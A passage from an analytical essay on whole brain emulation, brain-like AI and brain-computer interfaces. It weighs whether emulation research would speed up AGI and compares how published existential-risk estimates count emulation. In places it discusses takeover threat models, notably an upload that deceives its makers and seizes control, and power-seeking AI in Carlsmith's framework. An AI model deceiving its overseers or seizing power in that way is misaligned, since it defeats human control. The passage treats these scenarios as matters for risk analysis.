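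Writers on the subject also report a 2011 workshop estimate of an 85% chance that brain-like AI would arrive before emulation. The figure is hard to use without a first-hand account of who answered and what they assumed. It would be a strong warning against starting a large emulation programme if respondents assumed there would be one, but if they assumed no special effort, it would leave open whether a programme would make things better or worse.

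Expertise may also have affected the answers. A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute observed that the more neurobiology people knew, the harder they generally thought it would be to get brain-like AI from a partial emulation.

#### Eth's answer

Eth accepts that brain-like AI is the least safe route, but he doesn't think the danger rules out every kind of work on emulation. He compares the technologies each route needs. People building brain-like AI need general principles and can invent substitutes for whatever remains unknown, while people building an emulation need the details, including what happens inside living synapses. Neither electron microscopes nor MRI scanners can record that activity.

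Eth therefore favours developing nanoscale neural probes, tiny devices that would record chemical and electrical activity from inside a living brain. In 2017 nobody had built probes with the abilities he wanted. He thinks emulation is unlikely without them, but that developers of brain-like AI could probably succeed anyway, so he expects faster progress on probes to help emulation more than brain-like AI.

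He admits that probes would also help brain-like AI catch up with de novo AI. But he expects emulation and brain-like AI to arrive fairly close together because they have so much in common, while de novo AI could arrive much earlier or much later than either. Speeding up one technology by a given amount is more likely to change which comes first if the two would otherwise arrive close together. Suppose two technologies are equally likely to come first, and the gap between their arrival dates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years. Speeding one up by two years raises its chance of coming first from 50% to about 66%. If the standard deviation is twenty years, its chance rises only to 54%.

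Eth's choice of technology is less convincing than his reasoning about races. Probes of this kind could record how neurons change as an animal learns. Emulation researchers need those recordings to find the update rules, but designers of brain-like AI might want them even more. Those designers could use an approximate rule years before anyone could run an accurate copy of a person.

Others have suggested the opposite policy of improving brain scanning and avoiding improvements to models of neurons. Maps of the brain's wiring would probably help AI developers less than those models would. But researchers need computational neuroscience to interpret the scans, and Salamon considers it the most likely bottleneck for emulation. Better scanning alone might therefore give AI developers little help but also do little to make emulation arrive before other AI.

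### Whether copying requires understanding

Spillover would be a smaller problem if people could copy a brain without learning how it produces intelligence. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, describes a discussion of this at a Carboncopies workshop. Randal Koene, the group's founder, raised the possibility that emulation research would reveal crucial insights that nobody would otherwise have found, causing a sudden and harmful rise in AI's abilities. He and Sandberg discussed this and concluded that the research wouldn't necessarily produce such insights and might not help AI developers much.

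Wiley's suggested reason is similar to an idea in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, that builders could reproduce the low-level behaviour of neurons without understanding the algorithms the neurons carry out together.

But even Sandberg and Bostrom accept that builders would need some theory. Steven Byrnes, who works on making brain-like AI safe, thinks copying the brain without understanding it is impractical. He compares it to simulating a computer chip one transistor at a time, and claims that even the fastest modern computer couldn't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time that way. If he is right, builders of a practical emulation would have to find shortcuts, and each shortcut would reveal something about how the brain computes.

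### The case for mapping the brain anyway

Byrnes nevertheless wants more brain mapping. In comments on the post against emulation research, he agrees with its main claim about projects that aim to emulate a person. But he thinks some of the work such projects need, especially mapping whole brains, could make AI safer.

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that supplies its motives. He thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain thousands of small groups of neurons with specialised jobs, such as keeping track of loneliness. These groups help to determine what feels rewarding, and so what the rest of the brain learns to pursue. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes complains that most researchers who study rewards in the brain ask how a reward changes what an animal has learned,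 whereas he wants to know how the brain calculates the reward.

This second question matters more for alignment. Developers can build a powerful learning system without knowing why people feel compassion, but they might need to know this to make the system care about people for similar reasons. Progress on human motives could therefore improve safety without bringing AGI much closer.

At present, neuroscientists are likely to understand the learning part of the brain before the regions that produce motives. Byrnes thinks the cortex is easier to understand because it is so uniform, and researchers have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex alone. He estimates that researchers characterise only about ten groups of neurons in the motive-producing regions each year. If there are 3,000 such groups, the work would take 300 years at that rate. A complete wiring diagram could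 show which groups to study first, though it wouldn't explain what each one does.

He expects the same diagram to reveal little new about the cortex. Small studies have already described its recurring circuits. A connectome also records a brain at one moment, so it shows more about what an animal has learned than about how it learns.

The post is skeptical because a whole-brain map includes the cortex, and publishing it would probably make partial emulation significantly easier. It also questions whether anyone can understand what a very intelligent mind will ultimately value without learning about intelligence itself. If not, research that avoided the dangerous parts of the brain would fail to solve alignment.

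They also disagree about how much time is worth giving up. Both would like AGI to come later, but the author thinks people are very unlikely to solve alignment soon and is reluctant to lose even a little time for a small improvement in the odds. Byrnes thinks safety researchers will eventually need the data, and that a basic human connectome might take until 2040 or later even if work starts now.

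His distinction seems sound for mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem. It gives much less reason to record neurons across the cortex as they learn, which an emulation project would also have to do. The safety benefit is uncertain because developers might not be able to build a human motive into a system that learns very differently from a brain.

### What AI has taken from neuroscience so far

Binder's 2026 memo tests the spillover argument against the history of AI. An appendix, drafted by Claude, sorts 20 major advances by how much neuroscience influenced them. It finds a strong influence on only two, the original idea of a neural network and convolutional networks, which developers first used to recognise images, and a weak influence on five, including attention, the method language models use to weigh the relevance of earlier words. The other 13 include backpropagation, the standard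 way to train neural networks, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Even some of the apparent successes are doubtful. One is temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from changes in its own predictions. Richard Sutton published the algorithm in 1988, drawing on behavioural psychology and mathematics, and Wolfram Schultz's finding that dopamine neurons behave in a similar way followed in 1997. Binder's memo cites Gershman (2024), who argues that in the standard examples ideas have mostly passed from AI to neuroscience.

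Connectomes seem to have contributed even less. No disclosed feature of the leading AI models of 2025 and 2026 appears to come from a connectome, although companies now reveal little about their designs.

Counting advances this way can mislead, because they are not equally important. One of the two that owe most to neuroscience is the neural network, on which all the later language models depend. The post against emulation research also accepts that AI has gained little from neuroscience, but attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress. On that view, we know from past experience how useful poor brain data are to AI developers, but not what developers could do with a working model of how neurons learn.

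### The one-day estimate

The memo also estimates how much sooner AGI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation research. Let F be the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, T the number of years until AGI, and S the yearly spending on the kinds of neuroscience that might help AI. Over the whole period neuroscience contributes F × T years of progress, and the $100 million is a fraction $100 million / (S × T) of the total spending. AGI therefore arrives sooner by

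F × T × $100 million / (S × T) = F × $100 million / S

The number of years until AGI cancels out, because if AGI is further away, neuroscience has longer to contribute, but the $100 million is a smaller part of the total.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience (F) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of one year's relevant spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
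| AGI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The 3% is a judgement based on two kinds of evidence. The history of AI suggests about 20% over the field's whole history, on a generous count, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. Spending suggests 2% or less, since the world spends $100–200 billion a year on AI research and only $2–4 billion on neuroscience concerned with how the brain computes. If neuroscience contributed far more than its share of the money, AI companies would be making an enormous mistake by not paying for more of it. Binder considers zero the most likely value.

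The memo's calculation uses neuroscience spending of $1–2 billion a year, but other passages give $0.5 billion and $2–4 billion. The discrepancy makes little difference. With F at 3%, the answer is about two days if spending is $0.5 billion and about a quarter of a day if it is $4 billion.

The size of the project matters much more. A hundred million dollars is far too little to pay for a human emulation. If the effect grew in proportion to the money, $10 billion would bring AGI forward by about 77 days on the central figures and by a year on the high ones. The post opposing emulation research is about projects large enough to have a real chance of success, so an estimate for a small donation doesn't refute it.

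The calculation also assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI as much as a dollar spent on any other relevant neuroscience. But an emulation project has to find the rules by which neurons learn, which much other research doesn't attempt. If emulation funding were ten times as likely to produce something AI developers could use, the central estimate would be about eight days.

An average effect can also reflect a small chance of a large one. The high column roughly matches a 20% chance per decade that a neuroscience discovery speeds AI up by five years. For the $100 million project, an average of four days could then mean about a one in 500 chance of speeding AI up by five years. Someone who fears spillover could accept the memo's arithmetic and still worry about that chance.

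### Whether AI's lead has removed the danger

Spillover from brain research can bring AGI forward only if the useful finding comes before AGI does. If developers build AGI de novo in the early 2030s, a learning rule that neuroscientists discover in 2045 will be too late. Because de novo AI is ahead, spillover is a much smaller worry than it was in 2011, when many people thought AI developers might need the brain as a guide.

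The danger would be greater if AI progress stalled, because companies with enormous computing budgets and no idea how to continue would then have strong reason to study the brain. The post reports that a company called Flourish has already raised $500 million, five times the sum in Binder's estimate, and quotes one of its neuroscientists as wanting brain data "to support the discovery of the core algorithm". The post concedes that if a company like this found the algorithm first, an emulation project would have little left to leak and might become worth attempting.

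A moratorium on AI would also make spillover more dangerous, although Binder considers a moratorium the best opportunity for emulation. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but they can't easily stop someone from developing an algorithm on a few machines. A human brain learns a language from far fewer words than a language model needs, and runs on about 20 watts. If emulation researchers discovered how it does this and the method worked in software, other groups might be able to build dangerous AI with too few chips to attract attention. A government that allowed emulation during a moratorium would have to guard research on how the brain learns at least as carefully as the computers.

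Spillover would be worth taking seriously again if a learning rule measured in real neurons let a network learn new skills from a hundredth as many examples as backpropagation needs, and if that advantage lasted as the networks grew. Researchers could test this by training two networks of the same size, one with each method, on the same data and with the same computing budget. A company that obtained this result might well keep it secret, so the first public sign could be a sudden rise in what AI companies would pay for recordings of living brains.

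## What published risk estimates count

Emulations and interfaces could change the chance of catastrophe in several ways. Most published estimates of existential risk give one probability for AI, with no explanation of whether it includes risk from copied human minds, and they rarely mention interfaces.

An estimate of AI risk can hardly reflect emulation even if its definition of AI covers it. For example, a survey might define AI as any machine that can do human jobs, which would include emulations, but the respondents might be programmers who have never thought about emulation. Their estimates would then include almost no risk from it.

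### From an upload takeover to a single AI entry

Uploads were more prominent in Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks than in later lists. An upload takeover comes first in the category he calls "shrieks", ahead of a flawed superintelligence and a repressive world regime. He ordered each category roughly by probability, so he apparently thought an upload was more likely than badly programmed AI to cause this kind of catastrophe. Badly programmed superintelligence is fourth on his list of sudden extinction risks, which doesn't include uploads. He gives no probability for any single entry, but thinks it would be misguided to put the total existential risk below 25%.

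Bostrom also came close to describing the danger from interfaces. One of his crunches is a world government that protects itself from revolt with "advanced surveillance or mind-control technologies". Rafferty's 2021 statement that the risk from brain-computer interfaces had gone "entirely unnoticed" is therefore slightly too strong, although Bostrom didn't name a device or explain how it would work.

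By 2008 uploads no longer had their own entry. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked about "superintelligent AI" but not about uploads, the same year they published their roadmap for building uploads. They invited respondents to add other risks, and several suggested a totalitarian world government, but the published suggestions don't include uploads or interfaces.

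Uploads reappeared in 2015 in the AI chapter of the Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, which Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong wrote with help from Bostrom's institute. The chapter describes uploads as "one route to AIs". The foundation's *Global Challenges Annual Report 2018* again has a single entry for AI. It adds solar geoengineering to the list of risks and drops nanotechnology and bad global governance. A dictatorship that relied on brain-computer interfaces would have fit most naturally under bad global governance.

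Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) has an entry for "unaligned" AI. The word suits a machine whose designers failed to give it the right goals, but it fits Bostrom's upload less well, because the upload takes over to get what a particular selfish person always wanted.

### What the surveys asked

#### The 2008 conference

Sandberg and Bostrom circulated their survey at a conference in Oxford in July 2008 and asked for best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median answer was 5% for human extinction through superintelligent AI and 19% for extinction from any cause. They didn't report how many people answered. They also didn't define superintelligent AI, so respondents may have differed on whether it included a superhuman upload.

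The overall figure of 19% leaves some room for risks that weren't on the list. If the listed risks were independent, their medians would combine to about 16%. Respondents who didn't regard uploads as AI could have included them in the remaining three or so percentage points, along with asteroids and other unlisted risks. This gap is only a rough guide, because medians from different questions don't add up reliably and some of the listed risks overlap.

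The survey also counted only deaths, so none of its headings would have covered an upload that ruled the world for ever, or a permanent dictatorship that used interfaces, if either did so without killing people.

#### Müller and Bostrom

One survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), mentioned emulation by name. They contacted 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. The people contacted were participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI and two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human", a definition that an emulation of a capable adult would meet.

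Respondents chose which approaches might contribute most to such a machine, picking as many as they liked from a list of 17. About 40% chose neural networks and 29% chose emulation, the same share as for evolutionary algorithms. In the AGI group, 46% chose emulation, while none of the most-cited authors did. These shares imply that about two-thirds of the people who chose emulation came from the AGI conferences.

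An answer of "emulation" is ambiguous, because the respondent might have expected the first such machine to be a copied person, or might have expected spillover, in which emulation research teaches developers how to build something else. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, from the same series as *Superintelligence 27*, the question covered only synthetic AI and emulation, and left out other paths to superintelligence. Respondents who thought enhanced people would reach it first could not give that answer.

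Müller and Bostrom then asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The average for "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" was 18%. This figure assumes the technology exists and has no end date, so it isn't comparable with the 5% from 2008, which was for extinction before 2100 and allowed for the chance that nobody would build superintelligent AI.

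The AGI group gave an average of 24% and the most-cited authors gave 8%. None of the most-cited authors chose emulation, so their 8% probably includes little risk from it. However, only 29 of them replied, so up to about a tenth of the wider group could have favoured emulation without anyone in the sample choosing it. The AGI group's 24% may include more risk from emulation. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and their later predictions, so these figures don't show that belief in emulation made people more worried.

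#### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its surveys define high-level machine intelligence as the point at which "unaided machines" can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition excludes a person with an implant, who is neither a machine nor unaided, and covers emulations only if they cost less than human workers. At Binder's central estimate of $40,000 an hour, an emulated lawyer could outperform every living lawyer and still not meet the definition.

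In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% probability that the long-run effect of such machines would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. The median was again 5% in the 2022 survey and in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers.

Random groups of respondents to the 2023 survey also answered other questions. The median probability was 5% that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10% that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The second probability should not be higher, because inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to disaster.

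It would be a mistake to read too much into these definitions. Respondents who gave the narrower event a higher probability are unlikely to have considered that "future AI advances" could cover an emulation that AGI had built, or that "inability to control" would leave out an obedient army of emulations.

#### Forecasting tournaments and Metaculus

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to discuss their forecasts in teams and revise them. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. The tournament had separate categories for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, but none for whole brain emulation.

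The tournament treated humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. This definition would exclude Rafferty's world dictatorship, which might rule billions, and an upload takeover that left most people alive but powerless. A low figure from the tournament is therefore weak evidence that existential risk in the broader sense is low.

A Metaculus question asks whether any humans will be alive on 1 January 2100. Its definition of a human requires biological descent and excludes "ems" (emulations). If the last biological people chose to upload themselves and lived happily as software, the question would resolve as human extinction. A forecaster who believes that people survive uploading would therefore have to include this good outcome in their estimate of extinction. In July 2019, the forecasters' median probability of extinction was 1% and their mean was 8%, according to Aird's (2020)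 database of estimates.

The question doesn't distinguish between causes, so the probability of a takeover by emulations can't be separated from the rest. Metaculus's questions about when AGI will arrive don't provide that probability either, because the answers are dates, not probabilities of catastrophe.

### Estimates by individual authors

#### *12 Risks*

Pamlin and Armstrong count emulations as AI more explicitly than any of the surveys do. But one of the five factors they list as important for estimating the risk from AI is whether emulations will arrive before "true AIs", which implies that emulations are not true AIs.

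Pamlin and Armstrong give a 0–10% probability that AI will have an "infinite impact" within a hundred years, meaning that civilisation collapses without recovering or all human life ends. They expect uploads to have safer goals than other AI and to be less likely to become extremely intelligent, though more likely to suffer. They write that emulation could make AIs into "properly human minds" and possibly solve many problems. Including emulation therefore seems to lower their estimate, if it affects it at all, but the range is too wide to show by how much.

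Interfaces don't appear in the AI chapter. The report covers world dictatorship under bad global governance, for which it gives no probability.

#### Ord

In his book, Ord puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 at about 10%. In a 2020 interview he broke this down into a 50% chance that people create "something that's more intelligent than humanity" this century and a 20% chance that, if they do, they lose control of the future. A society of fast emulations might fit the quoted description, so the interview's wording is broader than the book's label of unaligned AI.

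His estimates also include the effect of people's efforts to avoid disaster. He thinks the total risk would be about one in three if humanity carried on as it was, but he puts it at one in six because he expects people to respond. If that response included a project to emulate safety researchers, the 10% would already reflect its benefit, and subtracting more for emulation would count that benefit twice.

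Risks from brain-computer interfaces probably fall outside Ord's estimate for AI. His book discusses lasting dystopias separately from AI, and he gives about 2% to "other anthropogenic risks", a category that includes both these and nanotechnology. He doesn't say how much of the 2% is for dictatorships, let alone for those that would need interfaces.

#### Carlsmith

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is useful here because he shows each step. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or business strategy, and that make plans based on a realistic understanding of the world. A fast emulation of an ambitious scientist could be such a system. He then multiplies the probabilities of six events, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

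| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| People are able to build such systems by 2070 and can afford to | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
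| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | About 5% |

In 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%.

An upload that deceived its makers and seized control would fit this sequence, but a dictator's army of loyal copies would not, because they would be doing what their owner intended. Hanson's economy, in which emulations outcompete people without breaking any law, would probably not fit either.

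Carlsmith's definition can cover some emulations, but his probabilities are for de novo AI, and someone thinking mainly of emulations would need different ones. His 40% for the third event reflects the difficulty of giving a trained system good goals. Developers who copied a person of known character might find it easier to get good goals, at least until the copy began to change. They might also have weaker incentives to use emulations if AI designed for the job were cheaper.

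#### How the estimates compare

In this table, "Included" means that the definition covers emulations, even if respondents may not have had them in mind.

| Estimate | Who gave it | Event | Probability | Emulations | Interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | One author | Any existential disaster, no end date | At least 25% | Own entry | Mind control, without a named device |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Conference participants, number not reported | Extinction through superintelligent AI before 2100 | 5% (median) | Unclear | Not listed |
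| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 respondents in four groups | Existential catastrophe, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 18% (mean) | Included | Excluded |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Two authors | Human extinction or permanent collapse through AI within 100 years | 0–10% | Included by name | Not in the AI figure |
| Ord, 2020 | One author | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 | About 10% | Unclear | Probably under other risks |
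| Carlsmith, 2021–22 | One author | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5%, later more than 10% | Only if they seek power in unintended ways | Excluded |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in several fields | Extinction through AI by 2100 | 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts (medians) | Unclear | Not listed |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Extremely bad long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence | 5% (median) | Included if cheaper than human workers | Excluded |
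| Metaculus, 2019 reading | Forecasters on the site | No living humans on 1 January 2100 | 1% (median) | Complete replacement by them counts as extinction | Count only if everyone dies |

### Collections of estimates and Rafferty's figure

Two linked collections contain many of these estimates. According to Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the first came from a literature review that three researchers compiled between 2017 and 2020. For the second, Michael Aird then combined the reviewed studies with estimates from other sources in a public spreadsheet and invited readers to suggest more.

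The 20 May 2020 version of Aird's database doesn't include Rafferty's estimates, because Rafferty didn't publish them until that August. Aird last updated the database in May 2023, so later versions could include them.

Brain-computer interfaces would be awkward to record in Aird's database because it sorts estimates by cause, and interfaces would mostly make an existing danger worse. Ord's figures for climate change, which are in the database, offer a precedent. He puts the probability that climate change itself will cause an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about 0.1%. Separately, he guesses that total existential risk would fall by 0.1 to 1 percentage points if climate change somehow stopped being a problem. The second number includes indirect effects, such as international tension and effort diverted from other risks. An estimate of this second kind would suit interfaces better than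 the total that Rafferty calculated.

A collection can also make estimates look more comparable than they are. Under AI, Aird lists about 5% from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and about 10% from Paul Christiano. Shah's figure is for catastrophes in which AI works against humans, while Christiano's is for how much the failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future. Christiano said he had made his number up. Aird warns that many of the people listed had probably seen one another's estimates, so several figures between 5% and 10% are weaker evidence than they appear. Copying can also introduce errors. The 2020 version gives Pamlin and Armstrong's figure for synthetic biology as 0.0001%, but their report gives 0.01%.

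### Why emulation ended up under AI

The best-documented explanation is that many definitions of AI cover any intelligent machine. Pamlin and Armstrong call uploads a route to AI, and 80,000 Hours calls emulation "a form of transformative AI" and refers readers to its profile on AI catastrophes. Müller and Bostrom defined the machine by what it could do, not how it worked, because they wanted to avoid familiar terms that people might associate with a particular group or opinion. Their wording meant that the risk figure included emulation, but they don't say they intended this.

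This explanation doesn't account for the 2008 survey, which had no definition. It also can't show that respondents thought about emulation, as the most-cited authors' answers illustrate.

Forecasters may also have left emulation out because they expected other AI to arrive first. 80,000 Hours gives part of this reason, saying that people will probably be able to emulate brains this century unless other AI changes the world beforehand. For the surveys, this explanation is an inference. It seems plausible for the recent ones, whose respondents had seen other AI improve rapidly, but less so for the one from 2008, when language models were primitive and Sandberg and Bostrom took emulation seriously enough to write a roadmap.

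A low probability isn't enough to explain a missing entry. Pamlin and Armstrong gave asteroids and supervolcanoes a chapter each, though they put the probability of an infinite impact at 0.00013% for asteroids and 0.00003% for supervolcanoes. Someone who thought an upload takeover had a one in 100,000 chance of ending civilisation would still have rated it more likely than either.

A third possibility is that emulations and other AI would do harm in the same way. Pamlin and Armstrong come close to saying this. They left some risks off their list because other entries already covered them or were very similar, though they don't explicitly give this reason for leaving out uploads. Much of their AI chapter would apply to emulations, including its discussion of mass unemployment, military competition, the suffering of artificial minds, and workers that employers can train once and copy at will.

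Emulations resemble other AI less closely in their goals. An AI designer might accidentally create a machine with goals no human has ever had. A copied dictator would have familiar goals, and better AI training methods wouldn't make the original person kinder. Emulations could also replace humanity without being conscious, while everyone believed they were the original people. A probability based on the failure of AI training would leave out these dangers even if its definition of AI included emulations.

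The fourth explanation is that forecasters may attribute some emulation catastrophes to AI. Binder thinks AGI might build the first emulations a year or two after its own arrival. If those emulations then took over, a forecaster could reasonably attribute the catastrophe to AI. This is an inference, because none of these estimates comes with a rule for such cases. The explanation would have been weaker in 2008, when many writers still imagined emulation as a separate route that might come first. Brain-computer interfaces raise a similar problem. A regime that read its officials' thoughts would use AI to decode the signals, so one forecaster might classify the result as misuse of AI and another as totalitarianism.

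Finally, a shortage of specialists does not explain very well why surveys haven't asked how dangerous emulation would be, and no survey author gives it as a reason. There may have been few specialists to ask, since the field is small and 80,000 Hours knows of nobody working full-time on whether to pursue emulation. But Müller and Bostrom reported results for groups of 26 and 29 people, and the organisers of the 2008 survey asked everyone at their conference about nanotechnology weapons, though few can have been experts on them. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists when emulation would arrive, and a survey like theirs could also have asked how dangerous it would be.

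Brain-computer interfaces are mostly missing from the estimates for a different reason. A person with an implant isn't a machine, so broad definitions of machine intelligence don't include them. The danger Rafferty describes would have to be counted under totalitarianism, but the 2008 survey and the Persuasion Tournament count deaths, and Pamlin and Armstrong give no number for bad governance. Caplan estimates the chance of a lasting world dictatorship but gives no separate figure for brain scanning.

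## When a separate estimate would change the total

Leaving emulations out of an estimate of AI risk distorts the total only if they have a fair chance of arriving first and would be much more or much less dangerous than what would arrive instead.

### Dividing the risk by what comes first

Four things could happen this century. The first machine intelligence at the human level could be an emulation, de novo AI or brain-like AI, or nobody could build any of them. If pᵢ is the probability of route i and rᵢ is the conditional risk on that route, the total risk is

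R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + p₄r₄

Each conditional risk covers any catastrophe on its route until the end of the century. On the emulation-first route, it includes the danger from any AI that people build later, as in the formula for two transitions. If de novo AI comes first and builds emulations a year later, and those emulations seize power, the catastrophe counts toward the risk on the de novo route.

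The probabilities of different routes can be added only if the routes exclude each other. A forecaster who added a 70% chance of AGI this century to a 15% chance of emulation this century would count every future with both twice. Asking which arrives first avoids this, as long as the forecaster decides beforehand what counts as arriving. An emulation that thinks for ten minutes in a laboratory would change very little, so a sensible threshold might be a year of skilled work.

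The sum needs a term for the case where nobody builds human-level machine intelligence this century, because otherwise the probabilities won't add up to 100%. The conditional risk in that term depends on whether the total covers only AI risk or all existential risk. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord adds nothing for the 50% chance that people build no smarter-than-human AI this century, because he is estimating only the risk from AI. An estimate of all existential risk would need a conditional risk above zero for this case, because nuclear weapons and engineered diseases would still be threats in a century without AGI.

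The weights are easy to leave out by mistake. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the law of total probability as an unweighted sum of conditional probabilities. With a 10% risk on each of the four routes, that sum would be 40%, but the correct total is 10%.

### When emulation can stay inside the AI figure

Both of the following illustrations assume a 10% risk on every route except emulation-first, including the route on which nobody builds human-level machine intelligence.

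#### Illustration A: a 1% chance that emulation comes first

The other routes have a combined probability of 99% and contribute 9.9 percentage points to the total. Emulation adds nothing if it is perfectly safe and one point if it is certain to end in catastrophe, so the total stays between 9.9% and 10.9%.

#### Illustration B: a 20% chance that emulation comes first

Here the other routes contribute 8 percentage points and emulation adds between 0 and 20, so the total lies between 8% and 28%. Someone who assumed that emulation was as dangerous as the other routes would estimate 10%, which could be almost three times too low.

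#### The size of the error

Let p be the chance that emulation comes first, r its conditional risk and b the risk on all the other routes. Then

R = b + p(r − b)

Folding emulation into the general figure assumes that r equals b, which introduces an error of p(r − b). The table gives the total for several values of p and r, with b at 10%. The 4% row corresponds to the earlier illustration in which AGI arrives after 2050 and someone has emulated a particular person by then.

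| Chance that emulation comes first (p) | Total if r is 0% | Total if r is 10% | Total if r is 50% | Total if r is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | 10% | 10.4% | 10.9% |
| 4% | 9.6% | 10% | 11.6% | 13.6% |
| 20% | 8% | 10% | 18% | 28% |

Safe emulations can lower the total by at most p × b, and dangerous ones can raise it by at most p × (1 − b). When b is 10%, the largest possible increase is nine times the largest possible decrease.

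Most of these differences are too small to matter. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers should show only "the right order of magnitude", and a change from 10% to 10.4% is far too small to affect that. But a similar increase would be large for someone who is optimistic about AI. If b were 0.38% (the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI), a 1% chance of emulation-first with a conditional risk of 50% would more than double the total, to about 0.88%.

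Folding the risk from emulation into a general estimate of AI risk is therefore harmless for people who expect de novo AI well before emulation, put the general risk at several percent or more, and want only the total. Given present forecasts, most people who publish such estimates are in this position. Folding was less safe in 2008, when emulation looked like a serious competitor to de novo AI, and it would become unsafe again if governments halted other AI development for decades but let emulation research continue.

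*Total existential risk*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that comparing risks by their share of the total assumes that existential catastrophes differ in probability but hardly in severity. This is usually reasonable, because almost any such catastrophe is far worse than a future in which humanity fulfils its potential. But a regime that tortured billions of emulations might be much worse than extinction, and a single percentage would not show that difference.

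### Technologies that act through other risks

Brain-computer interfaces change the conditional risks on the routes in this sum. They have no p of their own, because an implant isn't a mind that could arrive first.

Imagine a 20% chance that interfaces suitable for political control come into use this century. If they do, the chance of a permanent world dictatorship is 2%, and if they don't, it is 1%. The overall chance is

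0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.2%

Interfaces account for 0.2 percentage points of this 1.2%, because the risk would be 1% without them. A forecaster who already puts dictatorship at 1.2% would count those 0.2 points twice by adding a separate entry for interfaces. Interfaces could also reduce risk, for example if they let rival leaders verify a treaty. *Existential risk factor*, another wiki entry, calls something that makes catastrophe less likely an "existential security factor".

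According to Wiblin and colleagues, Ord thinks war between great powers effectively poses more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century, more than all natural risks combined. Adding that point to his total of one in six would be a mistake, because such a war would presumably destroy humanity's future through weapons, diseases or AI systems that he already counts separately.

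The contributions of several risk factors can add up to more than the total risk. *Compound existential risk* borrows an example from Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway at an airport crowded with traffic diverted by a terrorist attack at another airport. The congestion prevented controllers from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Preventing the attack would have prevented every death, and so would keeping the routes separate. If each failure is blamed for every death it made possible, the two together account for 200% of the deaths.

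A dictatorship that needed both implants and AI to decode their signals would raise the same difficulty. If its probability were 0.5%, removing either technology would lower the total by 0.5 percentage points, and removing both would lower it by the same amount, not by a full point.

Forecasters also need to know the direction of causation. The discussion in *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* points out that if catastrophe X is more likely given Y, then Y is also more likely given X. Dictatorships might be more common in futures with mass-market implants only because dictators ordered the implants. In that case, banning the devices would do little to prevent dictatorship.

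Some catastrophes might have no identifiable main cause. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive catastrophes, which advanced AI causes abruptly, with accumulative ones, in which smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds. Adding up the risk by route works better for decisive catastrophes. If unemployment, surveillance and weakened courts led to a permanent dictatorship over forty years, knowing which machine intelligence came first would explain little about why it happened. A forecaster could still compare estimates of the total risk with and without brain-computer interfaces.

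### A dictatorship that several entries already include

Forecasters may classify a thought-reading regime as totalitarianism or as AI-enabled lock-in (the use of AI to make a regime or a set of values permanent), so adding the two estimates can count it twice. If the regime's police were copies of one loyal emulation, an estimate for emulation could include it too. 80,000 Hours warns that emulated people could lock in values because they wouldn't age or die, and mentions stable totalitarianism among the worst outcomes.

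The usual correction is to subtract the overlap:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

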